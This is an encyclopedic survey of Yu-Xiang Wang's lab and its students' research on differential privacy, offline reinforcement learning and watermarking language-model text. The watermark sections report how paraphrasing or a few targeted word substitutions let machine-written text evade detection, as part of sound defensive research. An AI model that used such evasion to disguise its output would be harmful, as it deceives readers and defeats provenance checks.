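# Yu-Xiang Wang's doctoral students and their work on trustworthy AI

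## Wang's laboratory and the ideas its students share

Yu-Xiang Wang is a machine learning researcher and an associate professor at the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute of the University of California, San Diego. He started the Scalable Statistical Machine Learning (S2ML) laboratory at UC Santa Barbara in 2018 and moved it to San Diego in March 2024. Its doctoral students have worked on topics ranging from the pricing of goods to the theory of neural networks. Much of their research concerns whether people can trust a learning system to handle private data, make decisions in settings where it cannot experiment, or write text that readers may think a person wrote.

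Wang received a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2017 and spent a year as a scientist at Amazon before moving to Santa Barbara. According to *Yu-Xiang Wang's Homepage*, the laboratory designs faster and more efficient learning algorithms "with provable guarantees" and works on problems that AI creates for society, such as data privacy and abuse prevention. As of November 2026, Wang's list of recent interests included watermarks for generative AI, ways to make privacy guarantees practical, reinforcement learning, and the theory of deep networks.

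A provable guarantee is a theorem that the error, or the loss of privacy, stays below a known bound if the data and the algorithm meet certain conditions. Machine learning researchers more often rely on a good score on a test set, which may not carry over to other data. But a theorem is less useful when its conditions are unrealistic. In *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, Qiao and Wang (2025) openly acknowledge that the network in their proofs takes a single number as input, and that they do not show that training will reach the kind of solution their theorems cover.

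Some of the laboratory's research program predates the students. On an earlier homepage, from the Santa Barbara years, Wang named four advisors at Carnegie Mellon (Stephen Fienberg, Alex Smola, Ryan Tibshirani and Jing Lei) and listed past research subjects that included privacy and reinforcement learning but not language models. Wang did not mean the list to be complete, but it fits the impression that language models entered the laboratory later, through Xuandong Zhao and a second advisor.

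### The graduates and their posts

The S2ML Lab lists eight people with finished doctorates. The date after each position in the table is the date of the newest evidence for it. That evidence comes from the lab's own page only where no more direct source exists.

| Graduate | Doctorate | Subject | Next post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuqing Zhu | Computer science, 2023 | Differential privacy | Research scientist, TikTok (June 2026) |
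| Ming Yin | Statistics and computer science, 2023 | Offline reinforcement learning | Postdoc, Princeton (January 2025) |
| Rachel Redberg | Computer science, 2023 | Differential privacy | Postdoc, Northeastern (April 2026) |
| Dheeraj Baby | Computer science, 2023 | Learning from data that keep changing | Applied scientist, Amazon (June 2026) |
| Chong Liu | Computer science, 2023 | Choosing which experiment to run next | Assistant professor, University at Albany (June 2026) |
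| Kaiqi Zhang | Electrical and computer engineering, 2023 | Theory of deep learning | Scientist, Huawei (June 2026) |
| Xuandong Zhao | Computer science, 2024 | Watermarks and other safeguards for generative AI | Postdoc, UC Berkeley (December 2025) |
| Jianyu Xu | Computer science, 2024 | Dynamic pricing | Postdoc, Carnegie Mellon (January 2026) |

Laboratories update such pages slowly, so "now at" can be out of date. The laboratory's page is the only evidence for the current posts of Zhu, Baby, Liu and Zhang. In a CV from January, Xu (2026) dates the start of the Carnegie Mellon post to September 2024. Northeastern University's staff page *Rachel Redberg*, online in April 2026, confirms Redberg's post. For Zhao, there is a profile, *Xuandong Zhao*, that was online in December 2025 on the site of MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. Yin's post is the least certain. *On the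 Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025), a review article from January 2025, gives Princeton as Yin's address, but Yin was also looking for an academic job in 2024–25, so the Princeton post may well have ended.

Dan Qiao is not in the table because Qiao was still a doctoral student in June 2026. Qiao spent three years at Santa Barbara and then moved to San Diego with the laboratory. Qiao's December 2025 paper with Wang lists a San Diego address. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a dissertation or a new job.

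The work of Zhu, Yin, Qiao and Zhao bears most directly on trust. Zhu studied how to measure privacy loss, Yin studied how to learn from past decisions, and Qiao studied both. Zhao worked on marking machine-written text so that someone can recognize it later. Redberg could be counted as a fifth, but one of Redberg's main papers on privacy, written with Zhu and Wang, is also a chapter of Zhu's thesis. Qiao and Yin published together on learning with few changes of policy, and Zhu and Zhao published together on private prediction.

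Wang shares the credit for training them with other advisors. Zhao was advised by both Wang and Lei Li, a specialist in language processing who co-authored nearly all of Zhao's early papers on language models. Yin wrote two dissertations in the same year. The computer science one, *On the Data Complexity of Problem-Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, 2023), names Wang as committee chair. For the statistics one, the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Ming Yin* lists a different advisor, Sreenivasa Rao Jammalamadaka. But the title of that dissertation is about evaluating policies from old records, a subject on which Yin had been publishing with Wang since 2020, so Wang probably contributed more to it than the entry suggests.

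The US National Science Foundation gave Wang an early-career award of $500,000 over five years for privacy research. Wang told UC Santa Barbara that the award recognized the work of graduate students, and named Zhu, Redberg and Liu.

### Differential privacy

People can still be identified in a dataset after their names are removed. Netflix once released its users' film ratings without names, and researchers identified users by comparing the ratings with public ones on the film site IMDb. *Making Differential Privacy Practical via Modern Privacy Accountings and Data-adaptive Analysis* (Zhu, 2023) begins with this case and a newer one, in which researchers extracted email addresses and phone numbers from the language model GPT-2 just by querying it.

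Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any output. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006, and Google, Apple and the US Census Bureau have since used it. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbors if they differ in one person's entry. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbors D and D′ and every set O of possible outputs,

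Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

The randomness usually comes from noise that the algorithm adds to its answer. Smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.485, the factor e^ε is about 1.62, so an outcome with a 10% chance when a person's data are absent has at most about a 16% chance when they are present. Anyone who sees the outcome therefore learns little about whether that person's data were included. δ is a small allowance that lets the inequality fail slightly for very unlikely outputs. Zhu considers a guarantee marginally meaningful when ε is around 1 and δ is well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

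When an organization uses the same data repeatedly, as it does when training a neural network over thousands of steps, each use leaks a little information. Privacy accounting computes the total. The simplest method adds up all the ε's and all the δ's. That sum is always valid, but it can greatly overstate the privacy loss because the method reduces each release to a single pair of numbers before combining them.

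Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov proposed in 2017, keeps more information about each release. It describes the privacy loss by a function ε(α), with one value for every order α greater than 1. Write p(θ) for the probability density of output θ under D, and p′(θ) for its density under D′. The requirement is that for all neighbors

1/(α − 1) · log E[(p(θ)/p′(θ))^α] ≤ ε(α),

where E is the average over outputs θ drawn from M(D′). The ratio p/p′ measures how strongly an output points to one dataset rather than the other. A large α gives most of the weight to the rare outputs that are most revealing, and in the limit of infinite α the definition turns into ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0. When someone uses the data several times, the functions simply add up, order by order. To get back to the ordinary guarantee, one picks any δ and computes

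ε = ε(α) + log(1/δ)/(α − 1)

for whichever α makes the result smallest. (Other researchers have since found slightly tighter conversions.)

For example, a hospital might publish how many of its patients have a certain illness. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, and the hospital hides that difference by adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 10. For a count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the Rényi function is α/(2σ²), which here is α/200. If δ = 10^-5, then log(1/δ) is about 11.5, the best order is α = 49, and the privacy loss from one release is 0.245 + 0.240, or about 0.485.

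Now the hospital publishes the count 100 times, with fresh noise each time. Plain addition gives ε = 48.5, and δ grows to 10^-3. Since e^48.5 has 22 digits, this guarantee is worthless. Rényi accounting adds the functions, which gives 100 × α/200 = α/2, and converts only once, at the end. The best order is now about 5.8, so ε is about 2.9 + 2.4 = 5.3, with δ still at 10^-5. Plain addition gives a larger ε because it uses 49, the best order for a single release, for all 100 releases.

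A simple check suggests that 5.3 is about right. Averaging the 100 noisy counts cancels most of the noise, leaving a standard deviation of 1. A single release with that much noise has the Rényi function α/2, which equals the sum above.

The hospital published the same 100 numbers under both calculations, so its patients are equally safe under either. Rényi accounting lets the hospital prove a stronger guarantee, and therefore reach a given target with less noise. An ε of 5.3 is still well above the level of about 1 that Zhu has in mind. To get 100 releases down to ε = 1, the hospital needs noise with a standard deviation of about 49 with Rényi accounting, but about 480 with plain addition, which still leaves it with the larger δ. In a town with a few hundred cases, the smaller amount of noise leaves a rough count, while the larger makes the count useless. This difference is why Zhu could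 devote a good part of a thesis to improving the constants in such bounds.

### Offline reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, from the rewards that follow its actions. It usually learns by trial and error, which works for the game of Go, where losing a game does no harm. In *Towards Optimal and Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data and Limited Adaptivity*, the summary of a grant project, Wang points out that trial and error in medicine or in a power grid raises legal, ethical and safety problems, though such fields often already have plenty of data. Offline reinforcement learning uses only a fixed record of past situations, the actions people took in them, and what happened next. A researcher may want to use the record to estimate how well a new policy would do, or to find the best policy.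 Either way, the record shows results only for the actions people took. If 600 of 1,000 patients recovered on one drug and all three patients who got another drug recovered, a program that compares averages will choose the second drug on almost no evidence. Yin's work relies on pessimism, a cautious way of scoring actions with few records. Yin and colleagues explain that accurate prediction alone does not solve the problem either, because people act on predictions, and their actions change the data that come next.

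Qiao studied a compromise between learning by trial and error and learning from a fixed record, in which the program may try new things but may change its policy only a few times. In reinforcement learning, the students took up questions Wang had already studied. He had published on both offline evaluation and limited policy changes in 2019 with other co-authors, before Yin's first paper on offline evaluation and three years before Qiao's first on policy changes.

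### How a language model picks its next token

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It reads the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries or more. A separate procedure, the decoder, then chooses the next token. The simplest decoder always takes the token with the highest score. Most chat systems instead draw a token at random, with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the token's score and T is a setting called the temperature. If only three tokens were possible, with scores of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 would be about 71%, 26% and 4%. At T = 0.5, the first would rise to 88%. The chosen token joins the text, and the model computes new scores for the next one. Because the decoder is separate from the model, a company can change it without retraining the model,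 and the watermarks in Zhao's thesis that are added as a model writes rely on this. Privacy researchers already knew the same formula as the exponential mechanism, which they use to pick one option from many without revealing much about any one person's data. Zhao later worked on a decoder based on permute-and-flip, another selection rule from the privacy literature, and Wang announced in January 2025 that a conference had accepted the paper.

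## Research on privacy and on learning from past decisions, 2019–2026

### Why random samples strengthen privacy

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is to add noise at every one of thousands of training steps. In each step, the program draws a random batch of records, computes how each would shift the network's parameters, caps the size of each shift, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum.

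The random choice of the batch strengthens privacy. In Poisson sampling, each person's record enters the batch independently with probability γ. If γ is 0.01, a given person has no influence on about 99 steps out of 100, and an outsider cannot tell which steps those were, as long as the batches stay secret. If a step satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy on whatever data it receives, then running it on a Poisson sample gives

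ε′ = log(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)) and δ′ = γδ.

For ε = 1 and γ = 0.01, ε′ is only about 0.017.

This pair of numbers still adds up badly over many steps, and before 2019 Rényi accounting had no general formula for Poisson samples. Abadi and colleagues had derived a bound in 2016 that covers only Gaussian noise and very small γ. Zhu and Wang proved a bound for any algorithm. For Gaussian and Laplace noise it takes this form, for every whole number α from 2 up:

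ε′(α) ≤ 1/(α − 1) · log[ (1 − γ)^(α−1) · (1 + (α − 1)γ) + Σ C(α, ℓ) · (1 − γ)^(α−ℓ) · γ^ℓ · e^((ℓ−1)ε(ℓ)) ],

where the sum runs over ℓ from 2 to α, and C(α, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ things out of α. The terms come from multiplying out a mixture: with probability 1 − γ the person is absent from the batch, and with probability γ present. Every term that depends on the person's data carries at least γ². With noise of standard deviation 5 and γ = 0.001, for example, the Rényi loss at order 2 falls from 0.04 to about 0.00000004, a millionfold reduction. At very high orders, Gaussian noise loses this benefit and sampling hardly helps.

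No smaller bound is possible for these two kinds of noise. Other algorithms may need an extra factor of 3 on the terms from ℓ = 3 up, which at worst triples δ. The practical gain over older methods was a constant factor. With Gaussian noise, it appeared only after about 1,000 steps, but training a network usually takes more steps than that.

### Exact accounting

Rényi accounting still loses information when its bounds are converted back to ε and δ. For example, the function α/2 is a valid Rényi bound both for a count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 and for an old survey method called randomized response. In this method, people answer a yes-or-no question truthfully with a fixed probability, here 73%, and otherwise give the opposite answer. At δ = 0.3, the smallest ε is 0.277 for the noisy count and 0.471 for randomized response. Anyone who knows only the function α/2 has to assume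 the larger number for both.

In 2022 Zhu, Jinshuo Dong and Wang replaced the Rényi function with a characteristic function. Let L = log(p(θ)/p′(θ)) be the privacy loss for the output θ that the algorithm happens to produce. The characteristic function is

φ(α) = E[e^(iαL)],

where i is the square root of −1 and the average is over outputs on dataset D. (A second function covers outputs on D′.) Rényi accounting averages an ordinary exponential of L, and that average can be infinite. The complex exponential always has size 1, so φ always exists, and it determines the whole distribution of L. When someone uses the data repeatedly, the φ's simply multiply. A numerical integral then recovers the probabilities of L, which give

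δ = Pr[L > ε on D] − e^ε · Pr[L > ε on D′].

For the hospital that published 100 noisy counts, exact accounting gives an ε of about 4.4, where Rényi accounting gave 5.3.

A privacy guarantee must hold for all neighboring datasets, and the pair that is worst at one ε may not be worst at another. Earlier researchers who worked with the distribution of L left users to supply the worst pair. Zhu, Dong and Wang proved that every algorithm has a "dominating pair" of distributions, which are at least as easy to tell apart as the algorithm's outputs on any two neighboring datasets, and that these pairs combine correctly over repeated releases. They also noticed that existing calculations for Poisson samples covered only removing a person, although adding one requires a separate pair.

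When φ has a closed formula, the method is exact except for a negligible numerical error in the final integral. For Gaussian noise on random samples, the case that matters most for neural networks, φ has no closed formula, so the researchers approximated it and computed upper and lower limits on δ. Their results agreed with those of a rival method based on the fast Fourier transform, which is faster in this case.

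### Private labels for images

Private-kNN, which Zhu, Wang and two co-authors published in 2020, uses sampling to train image classifiers. It starts with a private set of labeled images and a public set of unlabeled ones. It labels each public image by a vote among similar private images, then trains a "student" model on the public images and these labels. Because the student is not trained on the private images, only the votes need protection.

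In an earlier method, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), the votes come from separate networks, each trained on its own slice of the private data. With 250 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of objects, each network would have 200 images and be right less than half the time. Private-kNN works without splitting the data. For each public image, it draws a fresh Poisson sample of the private data and finds the k most similar images in it. It adds noise to the largest vote count and drops the image if the result is below a threshold of about 60% of k. Otherwise, it draws another sample, adds fresh noise to the votes and releases the winning label.

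On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the program used 800 neighbors and a sampling rate of 3%. It first compared images by a simple, hand-designed description of their edges. This gave 1,022 labels, 82.5% of them correct, and a student with 86.6% accuracy. The program then compared images by the features the student had learned, which raised the share of correct labels to 94.4% and the final student's accuracy to 91.6%. Private-kNN reached this accuracy with an ε of 0.49, while PATE needed 4.96.

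| Images | ε | Accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.47 | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.49 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Market1501 (attributes of people) | 0.67 | 88.8% | 92.1% |
| CelebA (attributes of faces) | 1.24 | 85.2% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 2.92 | 70.8% | 80.5% |

Zhu calls the method practical at ε below 1, and it was on three of the five datasets. On CIFAR-10, a harder task, the method gave weaker privacy and lost more accuracy. It also depends on public images that resemble the private ones. For MNIST and SVHN, the public images came from the same collection as the private ones, but a hospital could not count on having such a close match.

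Zhu and Zhao's later version, Ind-KNN, keeps a separate privacy budget for each person and stops using that person's record once the budget runs out. In a comparison at equal accuracy on 2,000 CIFAR-10 queries, noisy training of a single model gave the strongest privacy on fixed data, with an ε of 1.5 against 2.0 for Ind-KNN. If changes in the data forced 20 rounds of retraining, the single model's ε rose to 6.2, while Ind-KNN's stayed at 2.0.

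An ordinary ε bounds the privacy loss for every possible dataset, including the worst case. In *Noise-adding and beyond*, Redberg (2023) calculated the loss for a particular person in the actual dataset, which can be orders of magnitude smaller, and found ways to publish that figure without revealing the data it depends on. Redberg, Zhu and Wang also generalized a method that privately tests whether a dataset is well behaved and, if it is, adds less noise.

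### Pessimism and the actual record

Yin similarly moved from the worst case to the actual case in offline reinforcement learning. Suppose action A has averaged a reward of 0.6 over 1,000 records, and action B 0.8 over only 4. Before comparing them, a pessimistic program subtracts a penalty that shrinks with the number of records n, say 1/√n. That leaves 0.57 for A and 0.30 for B, so it picks A. A program that could experiment might instead add 1/√n and try B, since a few more trials would show whether B is good. An offline program can't run those trials, and a pessimistic one will sometimes pass over an action that was better.

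*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (Yin and Wang, 2021) analyzes Adaptive Pessimistic Value Iteration (APVI), an algorithm that uses records of past decisions to choose actions in multi-step problems such as medical treatment. At each of H steps, a patient in some state receives a treatment (the action), which yields a reward between 0 and 1, and the patient moves to another state. APVI works backward from the last step. For every state and action, it estimates the reward and the chances of each next state from the records, adds the value already computed for those next states, and subtracts a penalty. It then picks the action with the highest score in each state. A cruder version uses a penalty of about H/√n for an action recorded n times. APVI uses about √(Var/n) + H/n, where Var is the estimated variance of what follows the action, so predictable actions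 get a smaller penalty.

Let v* be the expected total reward of the best policy and v that of the policy APVI finds. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

v* − v ≤ Σ d*(h,s,a) · √( Var(h,s,a) / (n · μ(h,s,a)) ) + H³/(n · μ_min),

where the sum runs over all steps h, states s and actions a in the record, and:

- n is now the number of patients in the record.
- μ(h,s,a) is the chance that the doctors who produced the record had a patient in state s at step h and chose a, so n · μ is roughly the number of relevant records. μ_min is the smallest of these chances above zero.
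- d*(h,s,a) is the same chance under the best policy. Thin data matter in the main sum only where the best policy would actually go.
- Var(h,s,a) is the true variance of the reward plus the value of the next state.

When the records cover everything, the best worst-case bound is √(H³/(n · μ_min)). A single rare treatment makes this whole bound worse, even if no good doctor would use it. In APVI's bound, a rare treatment that no good doctor would use affects only the last term, which shrinks like 1/n. If outcomes don't depend on chance, the main sum is zero, and quadrupling the number of patients cuts the bound to a quarter instead of a half. The worst-case bound also follows from the main sum by a short calculation, so APVI's bound is at least as good apart from its last term.

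This bound is the best possible in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. For individual problems, Yin and Wang proved a lower bound of the same form, but smaller by a factor of H/μ_min inside the square root. With ten steps and a rarest combination at 1%, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 32. "Nearly optimal" is a generous description of a gap that size, though Yin and Wang attribute it to their proof technique.

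All this assumes that the record covers everything at least one optimal policy would do. If a doctor has only ever used one treatment, the record cannot show that another is better, however many patients it includes. Yin and Wang's more general bound has an extra term for the loss caused by such gaps, and this term does not shrink as n grows.

The thesis extends the approach to problems with too many states to handle one by one. VAPVI, a variance-aware method, gives noisier records less weight. It is for linear models, where known features describe each state and action and the value is a weighted sum of those features. Pessimistic fitted Q-learning covers models that are smooth functions of their parameters, which in principle includes some neural networks. But its theorem requires different parameter settings to give measurably different predictions. Swapping two hidden units changes a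 network's parameters but not its predictions, so an ordinary network fails this condition unless one restricts its parameters.

Pessimism is not always the best choice. In their 2025 survey, Yin and colleagues discuss a result showing that, for single-step problems, pessimistic, optimistic and plain averaging methods are all optimal in the worst case, and each outperforms the others on some problems. Optimism can do better when the record rarely contains good actions. Yin and colleagues leave open whether it could also help in longer problems whose record misses the best policy.

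### Learning from patients' records in private

A policy learned from medical records can reveal something about the patients in them. Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Differential Privacy*, combined the two lines of research to prevent this. Their method ensures that replacing one patient's entire treatment history barely changes the probability of any resulting policy.

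APVI uses the record mainly through counts of how many patients in state s at step h received action a, and how many of those moved to each next state. The private version adds Gaussian noise with variance 2H/ρ to every count and sets negative results to zero. ρ is a privacy budget, meaning that the Rényi function stays below ρα.

Noise makes the counts inconsistent. Suppose 50 patients received a drug, of whom 30 improved, 15 stayed the same and 5 got worse. The noisy counts might be 52 for the total and 33, 13 and 9 for the outcomes, which add up to 55. The program looks for nonnegative outcome counts that are as close as possible to the noisy ones and whose sum is also close to the noisy total. It doesn't just use the sum of the noisy outcomes as the new total, because that would combine all their errors. This is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly, and solving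 it doesn't weaken the privacy protection because it uses only numbers that are already noisy. The program then ignores combinations whose count is so low that it might be pure noise, and adds a penalty for the noise in the others.

The main sum in the error bound stays the same as without privacy. Privacy adds a term of order

S · H^(5/2) / (n · μ_min · √ρ),

where S is the number of states. This falls like 1/n, faster than the main sum, so Qiao and Wang call the cost negligible for large datasets. But "large" can be very large. Take 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and ρ = 0.1, which corresponds to an ε of about 2.2 at δ = 10^-5. If the theorem is to hold with 95% probability, the program ignores any combination with a noisy count below about 144. The same numbers make the privacy term larger than 10, the highest total reward there is, until the rarest combination has more than 10,000 records.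 The algorithm may well do better than its bound.

Qiao and Wang tested only the version for linear models, in a simulation with 2 states, 100 actions, 20 steps and up to 1,000 episodes. This version did slightly worse than VAPVI, but the difference shrank as the data grew. In most cases it beat an older pessimistic algorithm that has no privacy protection. The theorem does not explain these results, because it applies only when the number of episodes is at least on the order of H^14, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, H^14 is more than 10^18. VAPVI's theorem has the same requirement.

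For online learning, where the program treats patients one after another and learns as it goes, the usual measure is regret: the total reward lost compared with using the best policy from the start. Qiao and Wang studied this case in *Near-Optimal Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning*, which Wang lists as a 2023 conference paper. A patient's own treatment may depend freely on that patient's data, but what all the others receive may barely depend on it. With A actions and T patients, the regret is at most of order

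√(H³SAT) + H³S²A/ε.

The first term is the best possible regret without privacy. The second is the regret that privacy adds, and it does not grow with T. In the example with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, at ε = 1, privacy adds about 500,000, and the first term reaches that size after 5 million patients. That might be acceptable for a national health service, but most of a single hospital's regret would come from privacy.

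### Few changes of policy

Ordinary online learning may change the policy after every patient, but in medicine a new policy can require extensive testing, ethical approval and a check against regulations, as Yin and colleagues point out. In 2022, Qiao, Yin, Ming Min and Wang asked how few policy changes an algorithm can make while regret still grows only like √T, where T is the number of patients. A 2019 algorithm by Wang and others needed a number of changes proportional to log T. The new one, APEVE (Adaptive Policy Elimination by Value Estimation), needs a number proportional to log log T. In base 2, log log T rises only from 4.3 for a million patients to 5.3 for a trillion.

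The program learns in stages that quickly get longer. Suppose there are a million patients and the loss from a bad choice is at most 1 per patient. The total loss in a first stage of 1,000 patients is then at most 1,000. The program uses the data from this stage to estimate the value of each policy to within about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, and discards every policy that is clearly worse than the best. The remaining policies lose only about 0.03 per patient, so the second stage can include about 32,000 patients before its loss also reaches 1,000. The third and fourth stages can include about 178,000 and 422,000 patients, and a fifth includes the rest.

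Each of the five stages can involve many policies, because the program may need a different one to reach each combination of step, state and action. The number of policy changes is therefore of order HSA · log log T. With the same 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, that is about 2,000 changes for a million patients. Qiao and colleagues proved that any algorithm with regret of order √T needs at least this many, up to a constant factor. For a hospital, the number of times the program has to stop and look at the data probably matters more, because an ethics board could approve a whole schedule of policies in advance. APEVE stops on the order of H · log log T times, which is about 43 in this example.

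APEVE had high regret, which Yin and colleagues put at √(H⁴S²AT), and a long computing time. The regret is larger than the best possible by a factor of HS inside the square root, which makes it ten times too large in this example. The computing time is impractical for all but tiny problems because the program has to compare all policies still under consideration, and here it starts with 5^100. Later in 2022, Zihan Zhang and colleagues solved both problems with an algorithm that runs efficiently, has the best possible regret up to logarithms, and stops only about H + log log T times. By the time of the 2025 survey, there was therefore little left to improve in these rates for small numbers of states.

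Describing patients by just twenty yes-or-no findings gives about a million possible states, and almost every bound above depends on S, the number of states. Linear models avoid this dependence on the number of states, but someone has to supply features in which rewards and the chances of each next state are exactly linear. The theorems also assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked frail but didn't record the frailty, the drug will seem worse than it is, and a penalty for small numbers of records will not correct the mistake.

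## Xuandong Zhao's thesis on watermarking language models, 2022–2024

Xuandong Zhao applied the laboratory's methods to language models. *Empowering Responsible Use of Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2024) examines how to detect text that a model wrote, protect a model from competitors who copy it, and keep a model from repeating secrets in its training data. The watermarked models date from 2024 or earlier and have at most 65 billion parameters, so the detection rates below may not hold for current models.

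### Secrets and copied models

Differential privacy can keep a language model from memorizing a secret such as a Social Security number, but it protects every sentence equally, and most sentences contain nothing secret. In *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, Zhao, Li and Wang (2022) require only that replacing a secret with a blank barely change the probability of any resulting model. Their method, Confidentially Redacted Training, removes repeated sentences and blanks out whatever an automatic screen flags as secret. It then trains normally on the sentences that pass a second, more cautious screen, and with added noise on the rest.

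Redaction strengthens the guarantee by the same formula as Poisson sampling. If the noisy training alone gives ε = 1 and the first screen misses 10% of secrets, ε falls to about 0.16 for a secret drawn at random, but a particular secret that the screen missed keeps ε = 1. Errors by the second screen are more serious, because missing 1% of secrets raises δ by 0.01, which is far too much by Zhu's standard. In tests on two sets of dialogues, the method barely reduced the models' ability to predict text.

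Companies that sell access to a model risk having a competitor train a copy on its answers. Zhao, Li and Wang (2022), in *Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP*, hide a signal in the answers that the copy also learns. Their method, DRW, is for models that sort text into categories. It uses a secret formula to turn each input into a number, then adjusts the model's output probabilities slightly so that they rise and fall with that number in a wave of secret frequency. The owner can later query a suspect model and look for the same wave. On all four tasks tested, every copy scored higher for this wave than every independently trained model.

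*Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking* (Zhao, Wang and Li, 2023) does the same for models that write text, using a method called Ginsew. Ginsew randomly splits the vocabulary in half and shifts probability back and forth between the halves. It also perfectly distinguished 20 copies from 30 independent models. When the copier swapped words for random synonyms, Ginsew's mean average precision (100% is a perfect ranking) fell to between 87% and 93%. Two older methods, which hide their signal in the choice of synonyms, fell to between 60% and 69%.

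### Unigram-Watermark

Unigram-Watermark also divides the vocabulary at random, but it does so to make the text itself recognizable. A secret key determines the green list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, usually half. Before the model chooses each token, the program adds a fixed bonus δ to the score of every green token. (This δ is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.) If the green tokens had a combined probability of 50%, the usual bonus of 2 raises it to 88%. The bonus changes little when the model is nearly certain. For example, if the tokens outside the list had a combined probability of 99%, they still have 93%. The watermark is therefore strong in free prose but almost absent when the model recites a known text.

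The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model or the prompt. It counts the green tokens among the n tokens of the text and computes

z = (green count − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ)).

Here γn is the expected number of green tokens in ordinary text. The denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count if each token is independently green with probability γ. In *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) suggest treating a text as watermarked if z is above 6.

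With γ = 0.5, an ordinary text of 400 tokens would have about 200 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 10. A text of that length with 280 green tokens therefore has z = 8. If someone makes 40 substitutions that each replace a green token with a red one, the count falls to 240 and z to 4.

In an earlier scheme by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the green list at each step depends on the preceding token. Substituting one token can therefore remove two green tokens, because the new token may be red and the token after it is checked against a different list. Forty substitutions can remove 80 green tokens, leaving 200 and z = 0. This is why Zhao and colleagues call the fixed list twice as robust.

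With the threshold at 6, though, 20 well-chosen substitutions are enough to evade detection even with the fixed list, compared with 10 in the earlier scheme. But an editor who doesn't know the list can't choose the most damaging substitutions. If the new tokens are green half the time, 40 random substitutions reduce the number of green tokens by only about 8, leaving z at about 7.2. In the earlier scheme, they reduce it by about 16, leaving z at 6.4.

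A threshold of 6 leaves room for repeated words, since with a fixed list every "the" in a text has the same color. Independent coin flips would almost never give even z = 5. But suppose that "the" and the comma each appear 20 times in the 400 tokens and that everything else appears once. The typical size of z in ordinary text is then about 1.7 instead of 1. The false-alarm guarantee is also for a randomly chosen key. Once a company has fixed its key, a writer whose favorite words happen to be green will score high every time. Zhao and colleagues propose a variant that counts each distinct token only once, which makes false alarms easier to control but catches somewhat less rewritten text.

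The guarantee that the detector will catch watermarked text requires two further assumptions, that the text is varied enough and that favoring green tokens now doesn't make them rarer later. A prompt can break the second assumption, for example by asking the model to name a color and then write a poem that never mentions it.

### Detection after rewriting

For the main tests, Zhao and colleagues had three models continue Wikipedia passages and answer questions from Reddit. For each model, they used 500 watermarked and 500 unwatermarked texts, all cut to 200 tokens. The watermark used γ = 0.5 and a bonus of 2. They then had other programs rewrite the watermarked texts that LLaMA-7B had generated, and set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked texts. The table shows the share of watermarked texts that the detector still caught.

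| Rewriting | Wikipedia, earlier scheme | Wikipedia, Unigram | Reddit, earlier scheme | Reddit, Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 57% | 87% | 33% | 44% |
| DIPPER (a paraphrasing model) | 39% | 73% | 37% | 64% |
| DIPPER, more varied setting | 49% | 78% | 43% | 69% |
| BART (a summarizing model) | 34% | 59% | 46% | 66% |

Unigram-Watermark did better after every kind of rewriting, but the detector still missed more than half of the Reddit answers after ChatGPT rewrote them once. The detection rate depends a lot on the set-up, and with the larger LLaMA-13B, the detector caught 85% of such answers after the same rewrite.

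Tests with simple edits fit the theory well. A common measure of a detector is the chance that it scores a random watermarked text above a random unwatermarked one. When the researchers swapped the positions of half the words in the Reddit answers, this chance was 98% for the fixed list and 70% for the earlier scheme, because the fixed list's detector only counts words and ignores their order. When they replaced half the words with synonyms, which changes the count, the fixed list was only slightly ahead, at 80% against 77%.

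With the threshold at z = 6, the detector missed 2.6% of LLaMA-7B's unedited continuations of Wikipedia text and raised no false alarms, though a few hundred texts are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. It also raised no false alarms on a set of essays by non-native English speakers, while seven ordinary AI-text detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of them. Those detectors rely on writing style, whereas a watermark detector tests for a pattern determined by the key.

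Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the watermark can change the model, measured by the Rényi divergence, the quantity used to define Rényi differential privacy. A bonus of 2 can change a token's probability by a factor of up to 7.4, so the proof alone doesn't show that readers won't notice. Better evidence comes from a test in which paid raters scored 100 watermarked and 100 unwatermarked texts from 1 to 5. The watermarked texts averaged 3.67 and the unwatermarked ones 3.66.

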